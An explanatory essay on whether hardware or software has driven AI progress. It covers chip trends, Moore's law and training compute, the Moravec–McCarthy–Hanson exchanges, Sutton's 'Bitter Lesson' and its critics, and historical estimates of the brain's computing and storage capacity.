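# Hardware versus Software as Sources of AI Progress

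## What do "hardware" and "software" mean in this debate?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad sources, hardware and software. Hardware means the chips, how many of them a developer has and how long they run. Software is whatever determines what the chips do, which in modern AI includes the data a program learns from as well as the program itself. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about which of the two was holding AI back. Some, most famously the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected machine ability to follow computing power, and compared computers with brains to predict when machines would catch up. Others thought that computers were already good enough and that nobody knew what program to write. The debate continues, partly because AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing and want to know what they get for it.

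Both words have several meanings. "Hardware drove progress" can mean that chips got better or that companies bought more of them, and the two claims have different implications for the future.

### Transistors, neurons and synapses

A transistor is an electronic switch, the basic component of a computer chip. It passes or blocks a current depending on the voltage at a control terminal. Designers wire transistors together into circuits that store a digit, add two numbers or compare them. More transistors let a chip perform more operations at once, and smaller transistors shorten the distance signals travel, as Shivam explains in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, puts 336 billion transistors into its Rubin processor, on two pieces of silicon that work as one.

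A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses. Chemical signals arrive at its branches and change the electric charge inside the cell. If the change passes a threshold, a pulse runs to the end of a long fibre, where it releases chemicals across a synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections among them, according to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* Synapses also change in strength, for example when the sending cell releases more of its chemical or the receiving cell adds receptors for it. These changes contribute to learning and memory.

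A synapse both passes a signal and stores information, while a transistor only switches. Rubin has about four times as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but that comparison means little without an estimate of how many transistors it takes to do the work of one neuron.

### Speed, and serial and parallel machines

Speed is measured separately from the number of parts. Older writing on computers and brains mostly uses MIPS (millions of instructions per second), where an instruction is one elementary command, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a number from memory. Current writing uses FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations done per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP, an amount of work, is easily confused with FLOP/s, a rate, but they differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour. MIPS can't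 be converted into FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because many instructions involve no floating-point arithmetic and a single instruction on a modern chip can trigger many floating-point operations.

A FLOP/s figure also depends on how precise the numbers are. Halving the number of bits (binary digits) used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to a rule of thumb in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. Common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. NVIDIA's rating of up to 50 petaflops for Rubin (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) is for 4-bit numbers, and real programs rarely reach that peak. Comparing it with an old chip's 32-bit speed combines the gain from a faster chip with the gain from less precise arithmetic.

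A serial computer takes one step after another. In a parallel computer many processors work at the same time on pieces of one problem. The gain depends on how much of the work divides into pieces. Suppose that a fraction P of a job can run on N processors at once, while the remaining fraction S has to run in sequence. The job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (P/N + S),

a relation called Amdahl's law. A tutorial from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory works through the case where 95 percent of a program divides: 100 processors make it 16.8 times faster, 10,000 make it 19.96 times faster, and no number of processors gets it past 20. Larger problems offer a way out. In the laboratory's example, a grid calculation has 85 seconds of divisible work and 15 seconds of sequential work. On a finer grid the divisible part grows to 680 seconds and the sequential part stays at 15, so the divisible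 share rises from 85 to about 98 percent and extra processors become worth having. The programs behind modern AI suit such machines well, since most of their work consists of multiplications and additions that do not have to wait for one another.

### Moore's law and price-performance

Moore's law, a trend in the number of transistors per chip, began as a remark about manufacturing costs. Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that at any given time there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. A chip with fewer components spreads the cost of its package over too few of them, while a chip with more is more likely to contain a defect, so the factory throws away more of its output. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. It had been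 doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

Moore based that forecast on a line through five data points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version people usually quote. The museum calls the prediction self-fulfilling because chipmakers adopted it as a target.

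Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but people often use it to mean that computers get faster. The two trends moved together for decades. As transistors shrank, engineers lowered the supply voltage and raised the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes per second. A chip's power consumption is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage, so lower voltages offset the extra power that faster clocks needed. By about 2004 the voltage could not fall much further, and a faster clock then meant more heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that the speed of a single processor grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, and forecasts about a twofold gain per decade afterwards. The number of transistors per chip kept climbing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more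 processors on the same chip, which brought parallel computing to ordinary machines.

More recently, the transistor trend has also weakened. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) compared the transistor counts of general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

Price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, matters more to buyers than transistor counts, and the two can diverge. NVIDIA's H100 chip of 2022 cost about six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, by Epoch AI's figures. Such gains come partly from denser transistors and partly from better chip layouts and less precise arithmetic. Speed can therefore grow much faster than transistor count. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times the 208 billion in its predecessor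 Blackwell, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026), but it runs at 50 petaflops, five times Blackwell's 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Specialisation can matter even more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor offers a gain equal to 26 years of ordinary improvement under Moore's law.

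Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years from one generation to the next. When it weighted chips by what customers spent on them between 2023 and 2025, it got a doubling time of 1.7 years, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a jump as buyers moved to Blackwell. Prices also include the seller's profit, so a company that builds chips for its own use gets more computing per dollar than one that buys from NVIDIA. So a slowdown in Moore's law need not slow price-performance by the same amount, although the easy gains from lower precision are mostly gone.

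### Three parts of hardware growth

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training an AI model. It is a product:

training compute = speed per chip × number of chips × training time.

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, ran at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic total might be 40 percent of that, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

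Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the total, but each is increased in a different way. Better chips come from engineering. More chips require mainly money, along with the factories and power stations to supply them. Longer runs require only more time, but Epoch AI estimates that the economic limit is about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI also found that all three factors have grown since 2018, and that the number of chips has contributed the most.

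Spending has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of the group's findings, lists compute and infrastructure spending by the AI company Anthropic at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending, which covers running models as well as training them, grew fourfold per year, while the performance a dollar buys has lately grown by about half per year. Older forecasts mostly predicted when a computer of a fixed price would reach a given speed, so they depended on price-performance. A company willing to spend a hundred times as much reaches that speed years earlier, without better chips.

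### Algorithms, data and training methods

In the early decades of AI, "software" mostly meant rules that people wrote by hand. Today's engineers write a fairly short program that learns the rest from examples, so "software" now covers algorithms (the design of the learning system and the procedure that adjusts it), training data, and training methods, such as the choice of exercises and feedback. Many authors call improvement in all of these "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI considers the name a bit of a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gain. One of its examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

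Researchers put software on the same scale as hardware by measuring how much computing it saves. If a new method matches the old one's performance with a quarter of the training compute, its compute-efficiency gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one. The measure is convenient but rough, because it treats the gain as one number. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the amount of training compute, usually growing as compute increases. The measure also cannot be applied to an ability that the old method would not have reached with any amount of compute.

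The border between hardware and software is also sometimes unclear. Low-precision arithmetic made AI cheaper because researchers worked out how to train with less precise numbers and designers built circuits that process those numbers quickly. Most accounts attribute the speed-up to the chip.

### Training a model and running it

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as layers of simple connected units, or neurons, in which each connection has a strength, or weight. A language model starts with random weights. It takes in a piece of text and guesses the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program compares the guess with the real continuation, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the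 weights accordingly. Developers call this stage pre-training. It repeats these steps over trillions of tokens and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. When someone uses the model, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and the network only has to produce its output.

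Training a model takes far more compute than using it to write one answer. In a standard network, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. Working out the corrections during training takes roughly another 4, for a total of about 6. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, thirty billion times less. Some newer designs use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers both figures. A company with enough customers can still spend more on running a model than on training it, especially since "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

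The distinction between training and running a model matters for comparisons with the brain. An estimate of how many operations a brain performs per second corresponds to running a trained model. It does not measure how much computing it would take to find the right weights. In humans, the equivalent process took a childhood and, on some views, all of evolution.

### Two separate questions

The computing an intelligent machine needs is measured in FLOP/s for running it and in FLOP for training it. People have tried to estimate these amounts by studying the brain. Better software reduces the computing needed.

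What limits progress at a given time is a different question, and the answer can change from one decade to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligent program needs 10^15 FLOP/s. While the fastest computer manages only 10^9, the hardware to run that program at full speed is missing, and quite possibly nobody could write the program either. If a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s exists but an intelligent program still doesn't, speed alone was not enough. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether what's missing is an idea or the much larger amount of computing needed for training. Researchers also need computers to find out which of their ideas work, so a shortage of hardware can look like a shortage of ideas.

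## Why expect machine ability to follow computing power?

### Turing's view of the problem

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected the program to be harder to produce than the machine. He was considering what a computer would need to do well in his imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". Engineers would also have to make some advances, but he thought they probably would.

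Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9. A store of 10^7 was already feasible. He thought speed probably did not have to increase, because the parts of a computer that resembled nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. But a brain has billions of cells all working at the same time, so a thousandfold advantage per part makes up little of the difference for a serial computer.

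Turing also estimated the labour of writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people could write the roughly 10^9 digits needed in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method and proposed a "child machine", a fairly simple program that would learn most of what it needed from a teacher. Experimenters would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution and hoped it would be faster. He did not estimate how much computing the trials would use, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

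### Moravec's argument of 1976

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, was working on stereoscopic vision, in which a computer judges distance from pairs of pictures. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe, was far too slow to do this in real time. Moravec (1976) turned the experience into a general argument about AI in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*.

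Moravec reasoned that if evolution produced intelligence several times, it need not be as hard to build as people assumed. Octopuses are molluscs, and the last ancestor they shared with vertebrates was something like a hydra, a simple water animal with a primitive net of nerves. Yet Moravec described a filmed octopus that, after many failed attempts, wrapped three arms around a sealed fishbowl and one around the cork, pulled, and ate the lobster inside. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and birds use different brain regions from mammals for some of the same kinds of learning.

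Repeated evolution is good evidence that intelligence did not depend on one freak accident. It is weaker evidence about how much search is needed to produce intelligence, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals to work with. Moravec argued that people search more efficiently because they can predict the results of simple changes, share what they learn and build in stages. Suppose a design has 20 parts and each part comes in two versions. Finding the best combination by trying them all takes 2^20 trials, about a million. A designer who perfects four groups of five parts separately needs only 4 × 2^5 = 128 trials, plus a few more to fit the groups together. The result will probably use more parts than the best possible design and run less efficiently, so designing complicated systems quickly in this way requires powerful hardware.

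Moravec concluded from rough calculations that computers of the time were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system. He thought the electronics industry could close this gap in a decade.

He compared the situation to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people who tried to fly without enough power for their weight, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With a strong enough engine, even a shingle will fly. Engineers then learned most of their aerodynamics from flying mediocre aeroplanes, and within a few decades they far surpassed the birds.

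Moravec compared AI researchers to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. Because their computers weren't powerful enough to run the obvious methods, they spent years looking for methods that needed less computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With more power, he argued, they could run rival methods and see which worked. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, could use the extra power to make that code more efficient, and better tools would in turn help to build even better ones.

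Moravec also tried to explain why his colleagues paid so little attention to the shortage. Early researchers had suspected that their machines were too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. He thought people later stopped mentioning the problem because they could do nothing about it and feared that sponsors would decide AI was impractical. He also blamed "scientific snobbery", the wish to discover laws of intelligence as physicists discover laws of nature, when the real work might be large-scale engineering.

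### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, wrote a page of comments the same month, generally doubting Moravec's conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought the computers of the time, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

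These positions are compatible. A computer might be powerful enough for some ideal program that nobody can yet write, but useless for the programs people have. Replacing it with a faster one could still be worthwhile, because faster computers help people find better programs. Moravec later recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec stated that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test using Moravec's own figures. Applying one simple operation to every point of a million-point picture took a PDP-10 about 160 seconds, and Moravec had assumed that the human visual system applies about a thousand such operations in succession. The computer could therefore do all thousand operations in about 44 hours, and a newer model, the KL-10, could do them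 in about nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy suggested that if Moravec knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should be able to demonstrate it on one picture.

McCarthy's challenge was a good one, because a slow computer can do anything a fast one can, given enough memory and time. But Moravec did not have a list of the thousand operations, and finding them would have meant trying a great many candidates, each taking nine hours or more. In a modern vision system, training finds the equivalent of those operations, and it takes far more computing than analysing one picture. McCarthy's test would therefore have shown whether the computer could run a known solution, but not whether it was fast enough for anyone to discover one.

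Writing an intelligent program for a 1976 computer would prove McCarthy's claim that the computers of that time sufficed, but no number of failed attempts would disprove it. The PDP-10 that Moravec described had about 9.4 million bits of main memory, a little over a megabyte. A language model with billions of weights needs thousands of times as much, which makes the claim look doubtful, though a much smaller intelligent program might still exist. McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976 is easier to test, because researchers can run the methods of that time on today's machines. In chess, at least, an old idea did very well once computers were powerful enough.

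### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec later gave historical evidence for his view in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He argues that the performance of AI programs tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he estimated to be roughly the brainpower of an insect.

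This was because AI laboratories bought cheaper and cheaper machines as computing got cheaper, and more and more researchers shared the funds. The table combines the machines in that paper with the prices Moravec (1998) gave in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
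| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1997 | personal computer | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |

After 1990 researchers' computers could get no cheaper, so the falling cost of computing gave them faster machines instead. Results improved in several fields at about the same time. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that recognised several thousand spoken words from any English speaker, on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. In 1996 a theorem-proving program, EQP, settled a question in algebra that had been open for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so a 1 MIPS computer would have needed nearly five years. The practical answer to McCarthy's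 point about slow machines is that few people will start a five-year computation without knowing whether it will work.

Moravec also noticed that faster computers changed the kind of program that worked best. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on feature detectors, which programmers designed by hand to recognise parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned the shapes from examples replaced them.

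For comparison, computer companies lent chess programmers some of their best machines throughout the lean decades because chess brought publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to IBM's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Over that time, the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew about ten-million-fold. But chess also has exact rules and a clear winner, and it attracted talented programmers and machine designers. Moravec himself credited a handful of good ideas, found by trial and error, alongside the extra computing power.

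The history fits Moravec's view, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from hardware, because the programs changed too. Sphinx II, for example, used statistical methods to learn from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Running old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones, would separate the effects of hardware and software, at least for tasks that both generations of program can attempt.

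### The median computer or the largest?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether Moravec was claiming that progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest computer that any AI researcher could use. If the median mattered, a sponsor could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If the largest mattered, Moravec's figures for typical machines were irrelevant, and he needed to show what computers the best-equipped researchers had between 1960 and 1990.

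Moravec replied that outside a few favoured fields nobody in AI had much more computing power. Supercomputers went mainly to weapons laboratories and codebreakers. A few AI groups received the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with thousands of small processors, but when Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. As for firing people, he calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would give each of them a hundred times the computing power, a lead of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would cost the field 90 percent of its funding. Hanson answered that by Moravec's own logic this would still be a good bargain.

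Moravec then conceded that if someone gave a few researchers an enormous amount of computing overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He made a small model of the trade-off between the number of researchers and the computing each one has. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100 MIPS computer, and assumes that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS and that a dollar buys twice as much computing each year. Each computer must become a million times more powerful, which takes about twenty doublings, so the computers are ready in year 20. If 500 researchers share the same computing budget, each has twice the power and the date moves to year 19. Ten researchers would have powerful enough computers by year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

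In this version, progress requires both computers and people trying things out. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked its most important part, a production function, which is a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers would produce with a given amount of computing. Without one, nobody can say whether the next million dollars should go to salaries or to machines. If extra workers never got in one another's way, he said, the best plan would be to stop research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers at once. Researchers can, in principle, estimate the function from data, so Hanson had turned a broad claim about history into a quantitative question.

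Hanson also objected to the choice of chess, vision and speech recognition as examples. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they obviously needed a lot of computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason for progress on such problems to follow processor speed. Moravec answered that most human knowledge is unconscious, and that a machine would need both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire those terabytes, but Moravec did not answer directly. Modern language models acquire knowledge by training on trillions of words, which suggests that acquiring it is largely a matter of having enough computing and text.

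### An objection from biology

Turing, McCarthy and Moravec all assumed that one can discuss the machine and the program separately. The biologists George Reeke and Gerald Edelman rejected that assumption in 1988 in *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, AI researchers started from Turing's theorem that a universal computer can carry out any algorithm. The researchers concluded that the details of the machine do not matter, that the brain is one more computer, and that to understand intelligence one only has to find the right algorithms.

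Reeke and Edelman replied that a brain has no separate program, and nothing like a computer's clock or its circuit for decoding instructions. An animal's DNA does not contain enough information to specify where every neuron goes and what it connects to, and the wiring differs even between genetically identical animals. Such variation would ruin a computer, but in their theory it is useful because the brain starts with a large variety of neuron groups and experience strengthens the ones that happen to respond well. No programmer has to list the categories of things in the world beforehand. Reeke and Edelman built an automaton called Darwin III, with an eye and a jointed arm, to show that this could work. It began with random eye movements and no built-in tracking skill. Connections that brought an object towards the centre of its view grew stronger, and after some practice it followed moving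 objects.

Reeke and Edelman concluded that AI should stop separating hardware from software, and predicted that it would succeed only on machines that were quite unlike ordinary computers and worked without programs. That prediction has not held up well. Darwin III was a computer simulation, and today's neural networks run on digital chips that carry out ordinary programs. These networks also learn by comparing their output with a desired answer, which Reeke and Edelman listed as an unbiological feature of the neural networks of their day. They were more accurate in saying that nobody could write down in advance all the rules a machine needs for everyday life.

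Their objection also complicates any comparison between brains and computers. Synapses store what a brain has learned, so an estimate of the brain's hardware that counts synapses includes some of what an engineer would call software.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known recent version of the argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that make use of computation win in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same. This is nearly true over the few years of a project, so the best way to improve a program in that time is to build in what people know about the task. Doing so helps at first and is satisfying, but the gains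 later level off, and someone using a simpler method with much more computation overtakes them.

Sutton gave four examples. In chess, programs that relied on deep search beat those built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that used search and learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, first in a competition in the 1970s and then across the field. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Search and learning seemed to him to be the two methods that improve indefinitely with more computation.

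Moravec had mainly argued that researchers needed more computing power. Sutton assumed that power would keep growing and advised researchers to write software that could use it. People had to invent search and learning methods, so his examples do not show that hardware alone produced the progress.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, within days. He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, because people design the structure of a network, choose how to train it and label its examples. The networks that label images so well are built to assume that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and learning this from scratch would raise the cost of training by "many orders of magnitude". Networks make strange mistakes when designers leave knowledge out. One mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although people know that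 stop signs are red. Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing, that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the human work.

Sutton and Brooks were fairly close on built-in structure, since Sutton had acknowledged that vision networks keep a few such assumptions. They disagreed about how much to build in and whether the amount would keep shrinking. Brooks was right about the expense, but computing kept growing because companies were willing to pay.

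Sutton's lesson is hard to refute as he phrased it, because it applies "in the long run" and a defender can answer any counterexample by asking for more time. A claim about a particular piece of human knowledge is easier to test. Researchers can train models of several sizes with and without that knowledge and see whether its benefit shrinks as computing power grows.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, comes close to such a test. It describes models trained by reinforcement learning without first being shown worked solutions. A model with 104 billion weights needed an extra, hand-designed reward to learn to set out its reasoning clearly and check its own answers. A model with a trillion weights learned to do both without that reward. Sutton would predict this result, but two sizes are too few to show how general the pattern is, and people still had to design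 the training method used for both models.

Samuel Albanie, who works on testing AI systems, extends the argument to AI as a whole and calls his version the "Compute Theory of Everything". He had spent months designing specialised vision networks at Oxford when, in early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power outperformed them. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) traces the idea to Moravec's essay and expects progress to continue because much larger computers are on the way. His experience fits Sutton's pattern, but his forecast depends on the link between hardware and performance that Hanson had questioned, and he does not try to measure that link.

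Sutton himself is not convinced that the most prominent AI systems follow his advice. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called large language models a dead end. According to Patel's summary, Sutton thinks these models cannot learn on the job, so developers will need a new design no matter how far they scale the current one.

The lesson may also fail in some areas. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that it holds where data are plentiful and conditions stay much the same, but that simple models with built-in knowledge do better where data are scarce and conditions change. Researchers can test this by training both kinds of model on records from one period, such as a hospital's data from before a change in treatment, and scoring them on records from the next.

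## How do transistor counts compare with neurons and synapses?

Moravec's claim that the computers of 1976 were a million times too weak depended on a measurement of the brain. The simplest method is to count the brain's parts and compare the total with the number of parts in a computer. John von Neumann did this in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). Computers did not yet contain transistors, so he counted vacuum tubes, the switches of the time. The largest machines had about 20,000, and he took 10^4 as typical. He put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at about 10^10, a million times the number of tubes in a typical machine.

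A tube took up about a billion times as much space as a neuron and used about a billion times as much energy, but it was faster. It could switch a million times a second, while a neuron needed at least 1/200 of a second to recover before it could fire again. That made a tube 5,000 times as fast, a figure von Neumann lowered to about 2,000 because tubes in a computer are not busy all the time. So a tube did somewhat over a thousand times as much work as a neuron but used a billion times as much space and energy, which made it roughly a million times less efficient. He traced the difference to the depth of the space in which a tube controls its current, which was about a millimetre. The membrane that controls the current in a neuron was, by his figure, about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick, and a thousandfold difference in length produces a billionfold difference in volume.

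Engineers have since removed that disadvantage. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) reports 4 trillion transistors on the company's largest AI chip, which covers 46,225 square millimetres. That leaves each transistor a square about a tenth of a micron wide.

Von Neumann returned to the subject in lectures for Yale that he left unfinished when he died in 1957. He expected efficient brains to have many slow parts working at once, and efficient computers to have fewer, faster parts working mostly in sequence. He also doubted that the neuron was the right unit to count. If a neuron responds to particular combinations of active synapses, not just to their number, one should count synapses. He thought this might raise the brain's total by a factor of 10 to 100. Current estimates of synapses per neuron would raise it by 1,000 or more.

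### Moravec's 40 trillion bits per second

Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, whatever its parts. He reasoned that a stationary rock computes very little because anyone can predict what it will do next, so he measured how many different things a system might do next and how quickly. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, its computing power is

log2(N) / t

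bits per second. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change about once a millisecond. He also assumed that neurons do the brain's processing, with no large contribution from chemical codes inside them. There are then 2^(40 × 10^9) possible next states. The logarithm of that number is 40 × 10^9, and dividing by a thousandth of a second gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second.

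Moravec also applied the formula to the PDP-10. In each microsecond it could carry out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many instructions give the same result in any order, so he lowered the figure to 8.5 million. By this measure, the brain was between 1.5 and 5 million times as powerful, which he rounded to a million.

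Most of that gap comes from measuring the two systems differently. Moravec counted individual switches in the brain but instructions in the computer. He acknowledged this, and calculated that a processor made of 100,000 switches, each able to change every 100 nanoseconds, has a power of 10^12 bits per second if one counts switches, which puts the brain only 40 times ahead. He preferred to count instructions because nobody can rewire a processor for every new task. But the figure for the brain is an upper limit, because it assumes every neuron can fire or stay silent each millisecond regardless of what its neighbours do.

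### Schwartz's 10^18 operations per second

In *The New Connectionism*, Jacob Schwartz (1988), a computer scientist at New York University, assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons, each sending about 100 bits per second. This gives 10^13 bits per second for all the signals inside the brain, a quarter of Moravec's number. He then estimated the work inside each neuron as it receives those signals, which made his final figure much larger.

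He gave each neuron up to 10,000 synapses, for a total of about 10^15. One byte (8 bits) seemed enough to record the long-term strength of a synapse. Four more would describe its short-term chemical state, which depends on how recently and how often signals have arrived. A neuron then has to combine 10,000 bytes of input with 40,000 bytes of synaptic state, 100 times a second. Schwartz put this at roughly 10 million elementary operations per second, or about ten for each synapse at each step. The total is

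10^7 operations per second per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^18 operations per second.

He described his estimates as uncertain by a factor of roughly 100, which gives a range of 10^16 to 10^20. He put long-term memory at 10,000 trillion (10^16) bytes, but 10^15 synapses at one byte each hold only 10^15 bytes. This error is well within his margin and does not affect the estimate of speed.

The 10^18 figure is the rate of computation needed to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. Schwartz added that a rate "many orders of magnitude lower" might be enough if someone discovered what the neurons were computing. Similarly, simulating the current in each transistor of a pocket calculator takes far more arithmetic than the sums the calculator is doing.

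### Hillis's 10^9 bits of knowledge

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, asked how much storage a machine would need for everything an adult has learned. Counting synapses gives an upper limit, since much of their capacity may be unused, and testing people's knowledge gives a lower one. For example, good players of twenty questions usually need nearly all of their yes-or-no questions, which suggests that they both know about 2^20, or a million, possible objects.

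His third method was to measure how fast people learn. In experiments with random syllables, people memorise at most about one item per second, and an item contains less than 100 bits. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would know less than 50 billion bits at the age of twenty. Hillis knew of no evidence that anyone, even people with extraordinary memories, can sustain more than a few bits per second. He settled on 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), give or take a factor of 100. Turing had guessed the same number for the imitation game.

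Hillis also estimated how fast a machine would have to read this store. He supposed that a practical format would take up ten times the minimum space, or 10^10 bits, and guessed that thinking requires access to a large part of it several times a second, which gave about 10^11 bits per second. He admitted that most of the measurements were evidence against his guess about access. For example, people take longer to recall an item from a longer list, which suggests that they search it one item at a time. He thought those experiments were misleading but did not explain why.

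The storage estimate has better evidence behind it than the speed estimate, but it depends on what counts as knowledge. If people stored images directly, Hillis's figure would be far too low, because the eye sends the brain more than a million times as much information as he allowed for memorising. Von Neumann's unfinished lectures give a much higher estimate of 2.8 × 10^20 bits, which assumes that every neuron takes in 14 bits per second for sixty years and that people never truly forget anything. This is more than 10^11 times Hillis's estimate, mainly because von Neumann assumed that the whole brain stores 140 billion bits per second, while Hillis allowed at most 100 and thought a few bits per second more likely.

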